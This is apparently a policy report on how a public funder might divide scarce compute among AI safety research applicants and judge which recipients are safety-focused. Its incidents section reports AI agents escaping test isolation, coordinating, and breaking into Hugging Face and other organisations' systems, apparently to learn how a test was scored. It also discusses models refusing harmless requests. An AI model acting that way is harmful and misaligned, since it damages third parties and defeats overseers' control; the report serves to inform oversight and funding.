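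The model assumes the regulator can tell the three uses of compute apart and enforce the shares. It also represents rivals only as a deadline, so they don't respond when the company slows down, unlike in the race model. And it assumes the danger ends when development does. If the danger continues at full strength afterwards, catastrophe is almost certain in the 75 per cent scenario, even if the company uses 14.8 per cent of its compute for safety.

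### Compute from outside the company

Gan doesn't study what happens when a public funder supplies the compute, so we can only infer the effects from his model. The most obvious is that the company doesn't have to delay its capability research or reduce service to its customers. The compute comes instead from whoever would otherwise have used the public machine, perhaps a team working on fusion or cancer.

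Taking compute from capability research also delays dangerous capabilities. Extra compute from an outside funder doesn't delay them, and it could even make them arrive sooner. Suppose a company with 100 units of compute uses 5 for safety research, and a funder gives it 5 more for safety. If the company keeps its own 5 in place, safety research gets twice as much compute. If it moves them to capability research, safety research still gets only 5, and the funder has in effect paid for more capability research.

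The largest companies use too much compute for outside supply to be practical anyway. Anthropic spent $5.56bn on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to the filing that Gan cites. Raising safety's share of that spending from 5 to 14.8 per cent would take more than $500m a quarter. The official's million GPU-hours are worth $2.5m, about what Anthropic spent in an hour. For companies of that size, a government would probably achieve more by requiring or negotiating a minimum share for safety than by giving them compute.

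The university group and the non-profit laboratory have little to give up for safety research, because they have no paying customers to serve and no frontier AI system to finish. The model's result on timing may apply to them too, since research finished early can protect against more of the danger that follows. A funder with cash has one reason to wait, because the same money may buy more computing in a year, but an official with a supercomputer can't save unused hours for later.

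## By what rule should a scarce pool be divided?

Funding applications in order of score can easily waste a small pool of compute. The top project may take compute time that would have achieved more if divided among several smaller ones, and scoring applications separately doesn't show when two projects would answer the same question.

Suppose the official has 10 million GPU-hours and receives five requests. Reviewers have given each project a value, and a project worth 12 would do twice as much good as one worth 6.

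| Project | Hours requested (millions) | Value | Value per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 12 | 1.5 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 1.8 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 2.0 |
| D | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

If the official gives hours to the highest-scoring project first, A takes 8 million. B and C each need more than the 2 million left, so D gets them, and A and D together are worth 17. If the official ranks projects by value per hour, D, C and B use exactly 10 million hours and are worth 20 together, but A gets nothing despite having the highest score.

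Ranking by value per hour can also go wrong, because a project usually needs all of its hours or none. With a pool of only 8 million hours, the official would fund D and C, find that B no longer fits, and fund E instead. Those three are worth 12, while B and C together would have used the whole pool and been worth 15. Comparing whole combinations of projects is safer. Five requests have 32 combinations, and 20 requests have about a million, which an ordinary computer can check quickly.

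Now suppose C and D would answer the same question, so D adds only 1 if C also gets its hours. B, C and D are then worth 16 together, and the best choice is A and D, which are worth 17. Reviewers who each read a few proposals are unlikely to notice the overlap, so someone has to read them all.

The choice of rule also affects what applicants ask for. Ranking by score gives them no reason to ask for less, while ranking by value per hour rewards small requests, even unrealistically small ones. If C asked for 2 million hours instead of 3, it would move to the top of the list, and it could ask for the other million when the work was half done. To prevent this, the official would have to check technical plans and be willing to refuse extra hours later.

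### How far do reviewers agree?

The calculation can select the wrong projects if the values are inaccurate. With no overlap between projects, A and D would be worth more than B, C and D if A's true value were above 15, so the official would choose wrongly if reviewers had undervalued A by a few points.

The reliability of reviews is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications, rather than from who reviewed them or from chance. It ranges from 0 to 1, and a common threshold for good reliability is 0.75.

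Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability of between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging the three to five reviews each application typically received raised this to between 0.50 and 0.65. The funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75.

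These figures follow from a standard formula. If one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has a reliability of:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.2, reliability is 0.43 with three reviewers, 0.69 with nine and 0.75 with twelve. The UK Metascience Unit, a government team that studies research funding, reports similar figures from a British trial in which applicants reviewed each other's proposals. Its *A year in metascience (2025)* gives a reliability of 0.4 with three reviewers and 0.7 with nine. The unit also found that this kind of review shortened the process by about three months. UKRI's open access call for compute used a similar system. At the same r, five reviews of each proposal would give a reliability of about 0.56.

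Choosing better reviewers may not help much. Hesselberg and colleagues found that consistently harsh or lenient reviewers accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement. Specialists in an application's subject disagreed about 15 per cent more than the average, although they may have received the most complex applications. Reviewers whose role required a more thorough assessment disagreed slightly less. Hesselberg and colleagues therefore expect clear criteria and extra reviewers to help more than training, but still expect only modest gains.

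An American experiment was more discouraging. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed. But according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, all the applications had eventually won funding, some after revision. Applications that are all good are hard to rank. In another experiment, 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, half of which had failed to win funding, and agreement was still low.

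Other studies have found reviewers more consistent. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* describes an analysis in which reliability improved once researchers included the full range of applications. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement in a large European fellowship and training programme, where three experts normally assessed each proposal. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* lists several reliability estimates of about 0.2 for a single reviewer, but also one of 0.80.

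These results suggest that reviewers can reject seriously flawed proposals but have trouble ranking the good ones. Safety research may be even harder to rank, because experts disagree about both which dangers matter most and which methods will work.

### Drawing lots above a bar

If reviewers can't reliably rank the good proposals, a funder can choose among them at random. According to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), the European Research Council, the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation have all set a minimum standard and drawn lots among the proposals that met it.

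In the example with 10 million hours, suppose reviewers reject E and pass the other four. The official draws the four in random order and funds each one that still fits. A is funded in a third of the draws, B and C in two thirds, and D always, because it is small enough to fit in whatever space is left. The average value is 19 if no projects overlap. That is better than funding the highest score first and only a little worse than the best possible choice, even though the official used the scores only to exclude E. If E also passes, the average drops to 15.6, so in this case the bar for passing matters more than any fine ranking of the projects above it.

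The main objection to a lottery among all passing proposals is that one that barely passes can win while a clearly better one loses. A design described in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) reduces this problem by funding the best proposals automatically, rejecting the worst and drawing lots only among those in the middle. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021) proposes narrowing the lottery by estimating how uncertain each proposal's rank is and drawing lots only among those too close to the funding line to separate. *Research Funding*, an early argument for lotteries in American medical research, proposes drawing from the top 20 to 30 per cent of proposals when there is money for 10 per cent, and letting the losers enter again four months later.

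Lotteries may also save effort, because researchers in an ordinary contest spend time polishing proposals to beat each other. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018) treats this as a trade-off between effort and the chance of winning. In its model, a lottery among the top 45 per cent of proposals gives researchers the same return on their effort as a contest that funds 45 per cent, no matter how few proposals the lottery funds.

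The largest British trial suggests that a lottery can also attract more applicants. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) covers the first three years of a lottery for small research grants in the humanities and social sciences. The number of applicants rose by about 70 per cent, so assessors had more proposals to check. About 60 per cent of applicants met the quality threshold, and assessors no longer had to rank their proposals.

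The share of applications from researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13 to 19 per cent, and their share of awards rose from 11 to 17 per cent. The gap stayed at two percentage points, so most of the rise in awards seems to have come from a change in who applied. The British Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it doesn't yet know how good the research will be.

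NERC (2025), the UK's funder of environmental science, found some evidence that its lottery was less biased than its earlier schemes, but the difference was small and depended heavily on which names were drawn. A lottery also can't correct any bias in deciding who qualifies for the draw. The UK Metascience Unit ran its own trials and simulations and concluded that there isn't enough evidence to call lotteries highly effective.

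Coe adds in *Metascience comes of age* that even a difference of 0.2 marks suggests that one proposal is somewhat better than another. A funder that ignores 0.2 marks needs a reason not to ignore one mark, or ten. The Swiss method gives a reasonable one by setting the cut-off according to how much the reviewers' scores vary.

Applicants seem fairly willing to accept a lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council was the first major government funder to use one. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) reports that most of the applicants surveyed agreed with it.

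Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, studied a German foundation that held a lottery before peer review in its programme for new ideas in university teaching. In 2024 the foundation received 6,033 short bids, drew 500 at random, invited full proposals from those applicants and funded 152. The researchers estimated that the whole process cost €4.2m in people's time, compared with €13.1m if everyone interested had written a full proposal. Women's share of awards was 38 per cent in 2022 and about 47 per cent in the two years with a lottery. But the 2022 round was first come, first served, so the change doesn't show how a lottery compares with ordinary peer review.

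A lottery before review would be a poor fit for safety research, because it could eliminate the few teams able to do a particular job. AISI shortlisted about one in eight applicants to the Alignment Project. If it had picked them at random, even an outstanding team would have had only about a one-in-eight chance of writing a full proposal.

### A few large awards or many small ones?

Some research achieves nothing below a certain size. A team that needs 8 million hours of compute to train a model can't do much with 4 million. For other work, each extra hour adds less as a project grows. If a project's results grow with the square root of its compute, as Gan assumes for part of safety research, four equally good teams with 2 million hours each will together achieve twice as much as one team with 8 million, provided they study different things.

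Small awards also spread the risk. Suppose a project that uses 500,000 hours has a one in ten chance of an important result. Sixteen such projects would have an 81 per cent chance of producing at least one, if their outcomes were independent. A single project that used all 8 million hours would need an 81 per cent chance of success to match that, and few research projects are that likely to succeed. But sixteen awards require many more reviews than one, and each of the sixteen teams must have someone who can run large experiments.

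Funders can't assume that reviewers judge large requests more reliably. Hesselberg and colleagues found no clear link between the amount an applicant requested and how much reviewers disagreed. But misjudging one large project can waste the whole pool. Nobody seems to have run a trial comparing large and small awards of compute for safety research, so the argument about award size depends mostly on what the research needs.

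A funder can reduce the risk by starting with small allocations. It could give eight teams 250,000 hours each, then divide the remaining 8 million among those with the best results. It can also review large requests more thoroughly. GovAI's *Submission to the Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing Initial Findings* recommended such a tiered system for NAIRR, the US programme that gives researchers access to compute, mainly because large amounts of compute can produce dangerous models.

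### What is everyone else neglecting?

A project is worth less if somebody else will do it anyway. In the example where C and D overlap, D loses most of its value once C has its hours, whether those hours come from the official, a charity or an AI company. The official therefore needs to know what others are working on.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 safety papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to a single topic.

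| Topic | Aim | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even of work that people struggle to check | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Understand what happens inside a model | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep models reliable when they meet unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce any tendency of models to gather power | 3 |
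| Honest AI | Make models report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous skills from models | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Create simple examples of deceptive AI and test safety methods on them | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduce dangers from AI systems that interact | 0 |
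| Controlling untrusted AI | Limit the harm a model can do if it doesn't behave as intended | 0 |

Companies don't publish everything. For example, they may keep secret a method for resisting attacks so that attackers can't study it. The researchers therefore also asked whether each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback does all three, which helps explain why it comes first.

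They concluded that companies had little incentive to pursue three of the topics with few or no papers: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. Controlling untrusted AI also had no papers but wasn't one of the three, so a low paper count alone doesn't show that companies will keep neglecting a topic.

The count stops in July 2024, and other funders have since become more active. ARIA, LawZero and Resolution are now funding or doing work close to safety by design, and some of Nvidia's promised compute may go to research on how AI agents interact. An official should therefore make a new count that covers work supported by charities and governments as well as work published by companies.

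Topics can also be too broad to show which research is missing. The non-profit laboratory in the official's pile wants to study human supervision of AI, the most crowded row of the table. But Delaney and colleagues expect companies to favour the parts of that topic that bring quick benefits. Companies will probably do less on ideas such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges between them, so the laboratory's project may be neglected even within a crowded topic.

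Neglect is not a sufficient reason to fund a topic, because researchers may avoid it because it is hopeless. It is not always a necessary reason either. Companies have good reasons to develop safety tests, but they also benefit if the tests are easy to pass, so Delaney and colleagues think governments and charities should support independent tests however much companies spend on their own. This favours the government institute in the official's pile. The university group also works on a popular topic, interpretability, but the topic suits universities well because researchers can make progress on it without the largest models.

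### When funders wait for each other

Funders who each make sensible choices can still all neglect the same work, partly because they use similar criteria. Suppose a good but unusual proposal has a 30 per cent chance of being accepted by each of four funders. The chance that at least one accepts it is 76 per cent if they judge it independently, but only 30 per cent if they use the same criteria and all reach the same verdict. If every funder asks for originality, as AISI did, none will pay to repeat earlier experiments.

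Another cause is that each funder hopes someone else will pay. Suppose a project costs £2m, and each of two funders values its results at £3m. A funder gains £1m if it pays, £3m if only the other pays, and nothing if neither does. If they can't coordinate, there is an equilibrium in which each pays with a probability of one third. Waiting is then worth an average of £1m, the same as paying, and the chance that neither pays is 44 per cent.

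With n funders in the same position, the chance that nobody pays is:

(cost/value)^(n/(n − 1))

With five funders, it rises to 60 per cent. More potential donors can therefore make a worthwhile project less likely to go ahead, because each expects the others to step in. Real funders talk to each other, so the problem should normally be smaller. But other funders may have held back while the Alignment Project was open, and it is now closed.

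Funders can share an application form and a pool of reviewers. The Alignment Project did this, and the Metascience Unit and Open Philanthropy jointly funded 23 research projects through a £5m call. Applicants write one proposal instead of several, and each funder can see what the others have turned down. But one mistaken rejection can then shut a team out of all the money. Funders can avoid this by scoring proposals separately, as the Alignment Project's rules allow, and letting any one of them fund a project the others dislike. This also lets a company among the funders favour research that won't embarrass it.

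Funders can also divide the field between them. If one takes interpretability and another takes tests for dangerous abilities, they won't duplicate each other's work, and neither can assume that someone else will cover its subject. But projects that combine both subjects may get support from neither funder, and a subject can lose all its support when one funder changes its plans.

Matched funding discourages funders from waiting for each other to pay. If each of the two funders promises £1m on condition that the other does the same, each gets results it values at £3m for £1m, and neither can get them by waiting. But the project fails if the second funder never appears. A match may also just move money from other safety work, and it favours applicants who already know wealthy donors.

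Some schemes require recipients to pay part of the cost themselves. ISED's *AI Compute Access Fund*, worth up to C$300m, covers two thirds of a small or medium-sized company's eligible costs for Canadian cloud compute and half for foreign compute. A company with C$900,000 in eligible costs must therefore pay C$300,000 if it uses a Canadian supplier, or C$450,000 if it uses a foreign one. Applying such a rule to every recipient would exclude many university groups and non-profits that have no sales.

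### Should safety have its own share?

Reviewers from other fields can undervalue safety research in open competitions. Suppose C and E are the only safety projects among the five, and reviewers who don't understand C rate its value at 1 instead of 6. Ranking by value per hour would then fund D, B and E, whose true combined value is 15. If the official reserved 3 million hours for safety and asked specialists to allocate them, C would get its hours, B and D would share the rest, and the total value would return to 20.

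Several groups have asked governments to give safety research more public compute. Dakota Cary of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, advised the NAIRR task force that NAIRR should support work on safety, security, privacy and equity, whether or not the results had commercial value, and help developers whom the market doesn't serve well. He also suggested giving some doctoral-level researchers as much compute as companies used for their largest models, which would now be far too expensive for most public programmes.

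A group of AI governance experts made a similar case in a submission to the UK government's *Future of compute review*. They recommended more compute for academics, especially those who study AI safety and security or develop beneficial uses of AI. They argued that this would improve both the academics' research and outside scrutiny of commercial research.

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, also wanted researchers to be able to spend their NAIRR compute budgets on using existing models over the internet. Many safety experiments need access to a powerful model more than raw chips, so a safety reserve that paid only for supercomputer time would leave them out.

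These three submissions asked for priority or better access, but their main recommendations did not set a percentage. AIGS Canada's *AIGS advises on AI Compute Allocation* (2024) presented AI safety as an opportunity for the government's new compute fund, but the fund's stated aims emphasise innovation, commercialisation and support for smaller companies. A fixed share would be harder for ministers to overlook than a general request for priority.

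The strongest argument against a fixed share is that it may be larger than the supply of good projects. If the official reserves 5 million hours for safety and insists on using them all, the official will fund both C and E. Only B fits well in the other 5 million, and the total is 16. If the official funds only C from the reserve and returns the other 2 million hours to the general pool, B and D both fit and the total is 20. A reserve therefore needs the same minimum standard as the rest of the pool, and a date after which other projects can use the spare hours.

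The Alignment Project turned down 41 shortlisted proposals, which suggests that a modest increase in support would fund worthwhile projects. But Resolution's founders say that experienced safety researchers are scarce, so a very large reserve might attract weak projects or ordinary research with a safety label. A funder could start by reserving a small share and raise it whenever specialists have to reject good proposals for lack of compute hours.

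A reserve can also limit safety projects to the reserved share, because reviewers in the open competition may decide that these projects should apply to their own pool instead. UKRI's reviewers could reasonably think so now that AISI has a dedicated track on AIRR. To prevent this, the funder can state in its rules that safety projects may also compete for the general pool.

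## How can a funder judge whether a recipient is safety-focused?

The best evidence about a recipient is the work it proposes and how it has behaved when safety required sacrifices. Published policies and overall ratings are weaker evidence, because companies can rewrite their policies and ratings depend largely on what companies choose to disclose. Motives are weaker evidence still, although in the model by Jensen and colleagues the effect of a subsidy depends on why a developer is careful.

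Once a funder announces its criteria, applicants will do more of what it rewards, or at least describe their work to fit. A funder can test any criterion by asking how easily an applicant with no interest in safety could meet it.

### Does the work improve safety or only capability?

Applicants may cite higher scores on safety benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) as proof that their work makes AI safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such scores mostly reflect how capable a model is.

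"Safetywashing" tested 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. It then combined each model's results into one capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between the models. This score captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the results. For each safety benchmark, the paper then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that benchmark and their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other.

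| What a high score is meant to show | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82% |
| It avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| People or AI judges prefer its answers | MT-Bench | 79% |
| It answers hard science questions, used in research on supervising AI | GPQA | 78% |
| It treats social groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
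| It resists prompts written to get round its safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| It doesn't just tell users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −67% |
| It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP (biosecurity) | −88% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with each other, so the first four safety benchmarks in the table look much like capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues put around half of the safety benchmarks they studied in this group. A company can raise its scores on them by training a bigger model and then present the result as progress on safety. The researchers call this safetywashing and list the wish to win grants as one of its causes.

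On the last three benchmarks, more capable models tended to do worse, so a bigger model alone won't produce a better score. But a very weak model can do well on such benchmarks, so a funder can't simply prefer them. A low correlation between score and capability also doesn't show that a benchmark measures anything useful.

These correlations compare different models, but a researcher can also test one model before and after applying a safety method. If the method raises the model's safety score from 60 to 70 and leaves its capability score at 80, that is better evidence than a new model that scores 70 on safety and 90 on capability. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to such comparisons voluntarily, but a funder can ask for them.

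Ren and colleagues go further and describe many methods for supervising very capable AI as repackaged capability research. Their data don't establish this, since a worthwhile field can have poor benchmarks. The official could ask the non-profit laboratory in the pile, which works on such methods, to measure how often people reach the right answer with and without its method, using the same AI system both times.

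Later studies found more problems with safety benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks that claimed to measure the same safety property often ranked the models differently. Two benchmarks were more likely to agree if both used an AI model to mark the answers than if both claimed to measure the same thing. Desai and colleagues caution that a word such as "bias" may cover several distinct problems, so weak agreement doesn't necessarily mean the benchmarks are badly made.

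They also found that accuracy on BBQ, a common bias benchmark, correlated more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Recent commercial releases often report BBQ as their only bias benchmark. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so an applicant that reports only refusals of harmful requests may be hiding how often its model refuses harmless ones.

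For AI agents, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared four safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe, and 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets a headline score of:

2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

That beats five of the 21 real models with valid results, although the program can't tell safe from unsafe at all.

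AgentHarm, another of the four, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Llama 3.1 8B ranked safest of 18 models on it, but second-lowest on a science test. It may have ranked safest partly because it couldn't finish the tasks, since failing a task scores much like refusing it. On R-Judge, the same model recognised only 4 per cent of the harmless records as harmless. In results from seven models, those that did well on one of these two benchmarks tended to do badly on the other, but the pattern disappeared with 18 models. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once and call their analysis exploratory, so their results are more useful as a warning about small samples than as a ranking of models.

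### How far can a funder rely on a written policy?

A safety policy is good evidence of what a company will do when the burden is reasonable, and much weaker evidence of what it will do when safety might make it fall behind competitors. Anthropic's policy is the clearest example. Before February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards. The earliest version said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

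Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this commitment with a list of what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't promise to follow the second list alone, though it expects to meet some of the recommendations anyway, such as those on known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It commits to staying in line with the whole second list only when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. It also publishes safety goals, which it calls "public goals" rather than hard commitments.

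Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds for dangerous abilities had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Longer laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and some safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

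Anthropic also argues in the new policy that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The race models support parts of this argument, but Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet, so it gave up the pledge before the pledge had required it to pause. It also says it recognised from the start that it probably couldn't provide the strongest safeguards alone, and had hoped governments would be helping by the time those safeguards were needed.

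Some people had thought the pledge was firmer than that. A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the company was now "basically giving up on hard commitments". In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund called it the policy's most significant update so far.

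To comply with its old policy, Anthropic built filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it turned on stricter safeguards in May 2025. The new policy adds risk reports every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some cases, which should give funders more to check.

Anthropic could make all these changes because it writes its own policy. Version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect less than six weeks after version 3.0. Other companies have the same freedom. OpenAI's pledge of 20 per cent of its compute had no outside enforcer either, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. The official should mark all of them down for this, including companies that explained themselves less fully than Anthropic did. The funder should put any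 promise that matters to it in the grant agreement, which the recipient can't change alone.

### What do the 2026 incidents show about conduct?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

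Anthropic had similar failures. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had entered three real organisations' systems during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

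The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reasonably treats the incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI as evidence that developers already struggle to monitor and control new models. A funder can learn less from the incidents about which developer is safest, because nobody has published how many comparable tests each one ran. A developer that never tests its agents' hacking skills can't have an accident during such a test, but it may know less about the dangers of its models.

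Whether disclosing a serious incident should count for or against a recipient depends partly on how likely it is that developers that disclose nothing have had one too. Suppose half of all developers have had a serious incident, and 60 per cent of those disclose it. A developer that has disclosed nothing then has a 29 per cent chance of having had one. If only 20 per cent disclose, the chance is 44 per cent. A funder that rejected every developer with a disclosed incident would give the others a reason to hide theirs, which would make non-disclosure even weaker evidence that no incident had occurred.

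The official should therefore count the incident against the developer and prompt disclosure in its favour. An incident that somebody else uncovers should cost an applicant more than the same incident reported by the applicant. To apply one standard, the official could ask every applicant for a written list of incidents from the past two years, with answers to the same questions:

- Who noticed the problem, and how quickly?
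- When did the developer tell the people affected?
- Could independent investigators see the evidence?
- What did the developer change, and has the problem happened again?

By this standard, OpenAI does poorly on detection. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says its AI agents escaped a secure ‘sandbox’ again last weekend and is pausing...* (2026). OpenAI does better on openness, since METR could investigate and publish. Anthropic volunteered information about its own breaches, but some were months old. OpenAI had another escape in September, which suggests its first repairs were incomplete. This time, it reported the problem within days. The official should ask Anthropic whether its fourth incident happened before or after its own repairs.

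The standard also applies to companies that have received less attention. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute noted an incident at Alibaba Cloud in which an AI agent acted without permission, and thought the company had handled it properly. Developers with no known incidents shouldn't get full marks until they have answered the same questions.

### What do outside ratings add?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index, which rates the largest developers' safety practices. For the July 2026 edition, the institute chose 37 indicators in six areas, gathered public documents and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, and each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area,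 counting an A as 4, a C as 2 and an F as 0, and then averaged the six areas.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | C− |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F | D− |
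| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

A funder worried mainly about catastrophes should look at the grades for separate areas before the overall grade. Anthropic and OpenAI have the same letter grade in existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. They also have matching grades in risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous abilities. Much of Anthropic's overall lead comes from governance, openness and its record on present harms.

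The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It often can't tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. A company could improve its grade by publishing more documents without becoming any safer, and answering the institute's survey is one of the indicators. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, though a developer could take great care and still oppose that policy.

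Small differences in AI Safety Index scores mean little. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed, and studies of grant review suggest that small groups of reviewers often disagree widely. The evidence also ends on 3 June, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs in use.

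The Index is better evidence about the industry as a whole, because the same weaknesses appear across companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted it as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. A more basic limit for choosing recipients is that the Index covers only nine large companies, so at most one of the official's five applicants would have a grade.

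### Security, governance and the ability to use compute

A safety-focused recipient must protect dangerous models from theft and, as the 2026 incidents showed, keep its own agents out of other people's systems. Outsiders know little about how well developers do either. The Future of Life Institute couldn't assess spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it. Written security policies are easy to produce, so a funder would learn more by hiring specialists to try to break into a developer's systems and to test whether an agent could get out.

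The security standard should depend on what the recipient holds. The university group wants to study an existing model, and if that model's weights are already public, there is nothing to steal. The young company would create a new model, so it needs stronger protection. Anthropic recommends security roughly at the fourth of RAND's five levels for AI that could help skilled teams create weapons more harmful than past pandemics. That would be far beyond the means of most small applicants, and an official should hesitate to help them build such a model, even if their founders are sincere.

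Governance determines who can stop a project and whether staff can safely report a danger. Of the nine rated companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Meta shared details of a reasonable one, but the reviewers thought Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising the company. OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release against its executives' wishes.

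Formal powers can also fail in practice, as OpenAI's board found when it dismissed Sam Altman. A funder should look for occasions when someone used such a power and the decision held, for example by delaying a release or publishing an unwelcome result. A small non-profit may have no such record, in which case the funder can ask who sits on its board and whether a single donor could close it down.

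Even a sincere recipient with good governance may waste compute. Over six months, the university group's 60,000 hours would keep about 14 chips busy day and night, the non-profit laboratory's 300,000 about 68, and the young company's 800,000 about 183. The official can ask who will run that many chips and whether the recipient's software already works on several at once. UKRI's short trial awards are a more reliable test of this than a CV. Insisting on a long record of large experiments would favour groups that already have compute.

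A small request for compute isn't a sign of weak research. Desai and colleagues needed only about 1,050 GPU-hours for their whole study of 56 benchmarks, less than 2 per cent of what the university group wants.

### Should support go to developers or to outsiders?

Developers can study their newest models before anyone else, and they employ many of the people who understand them. Outsiders can publish bad news about a model without damaging their own sales, and most of them need compute far more. The five kinds of applicant combine these advantages differently:

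| Recipient | Main advantage | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Newest models and experienced staff | Can pay for the work itself |
| Young company | May try a design that large developers ignore | Needs a product and future investors |
| Non-profit laboratory | Can choose work with no commercial value | May depend on one donor |
| University group | Free to publish, with little compute of its own | Limited access to the newest models |
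| State institute | Public mandate and no product to sell | Depends on developers for access |

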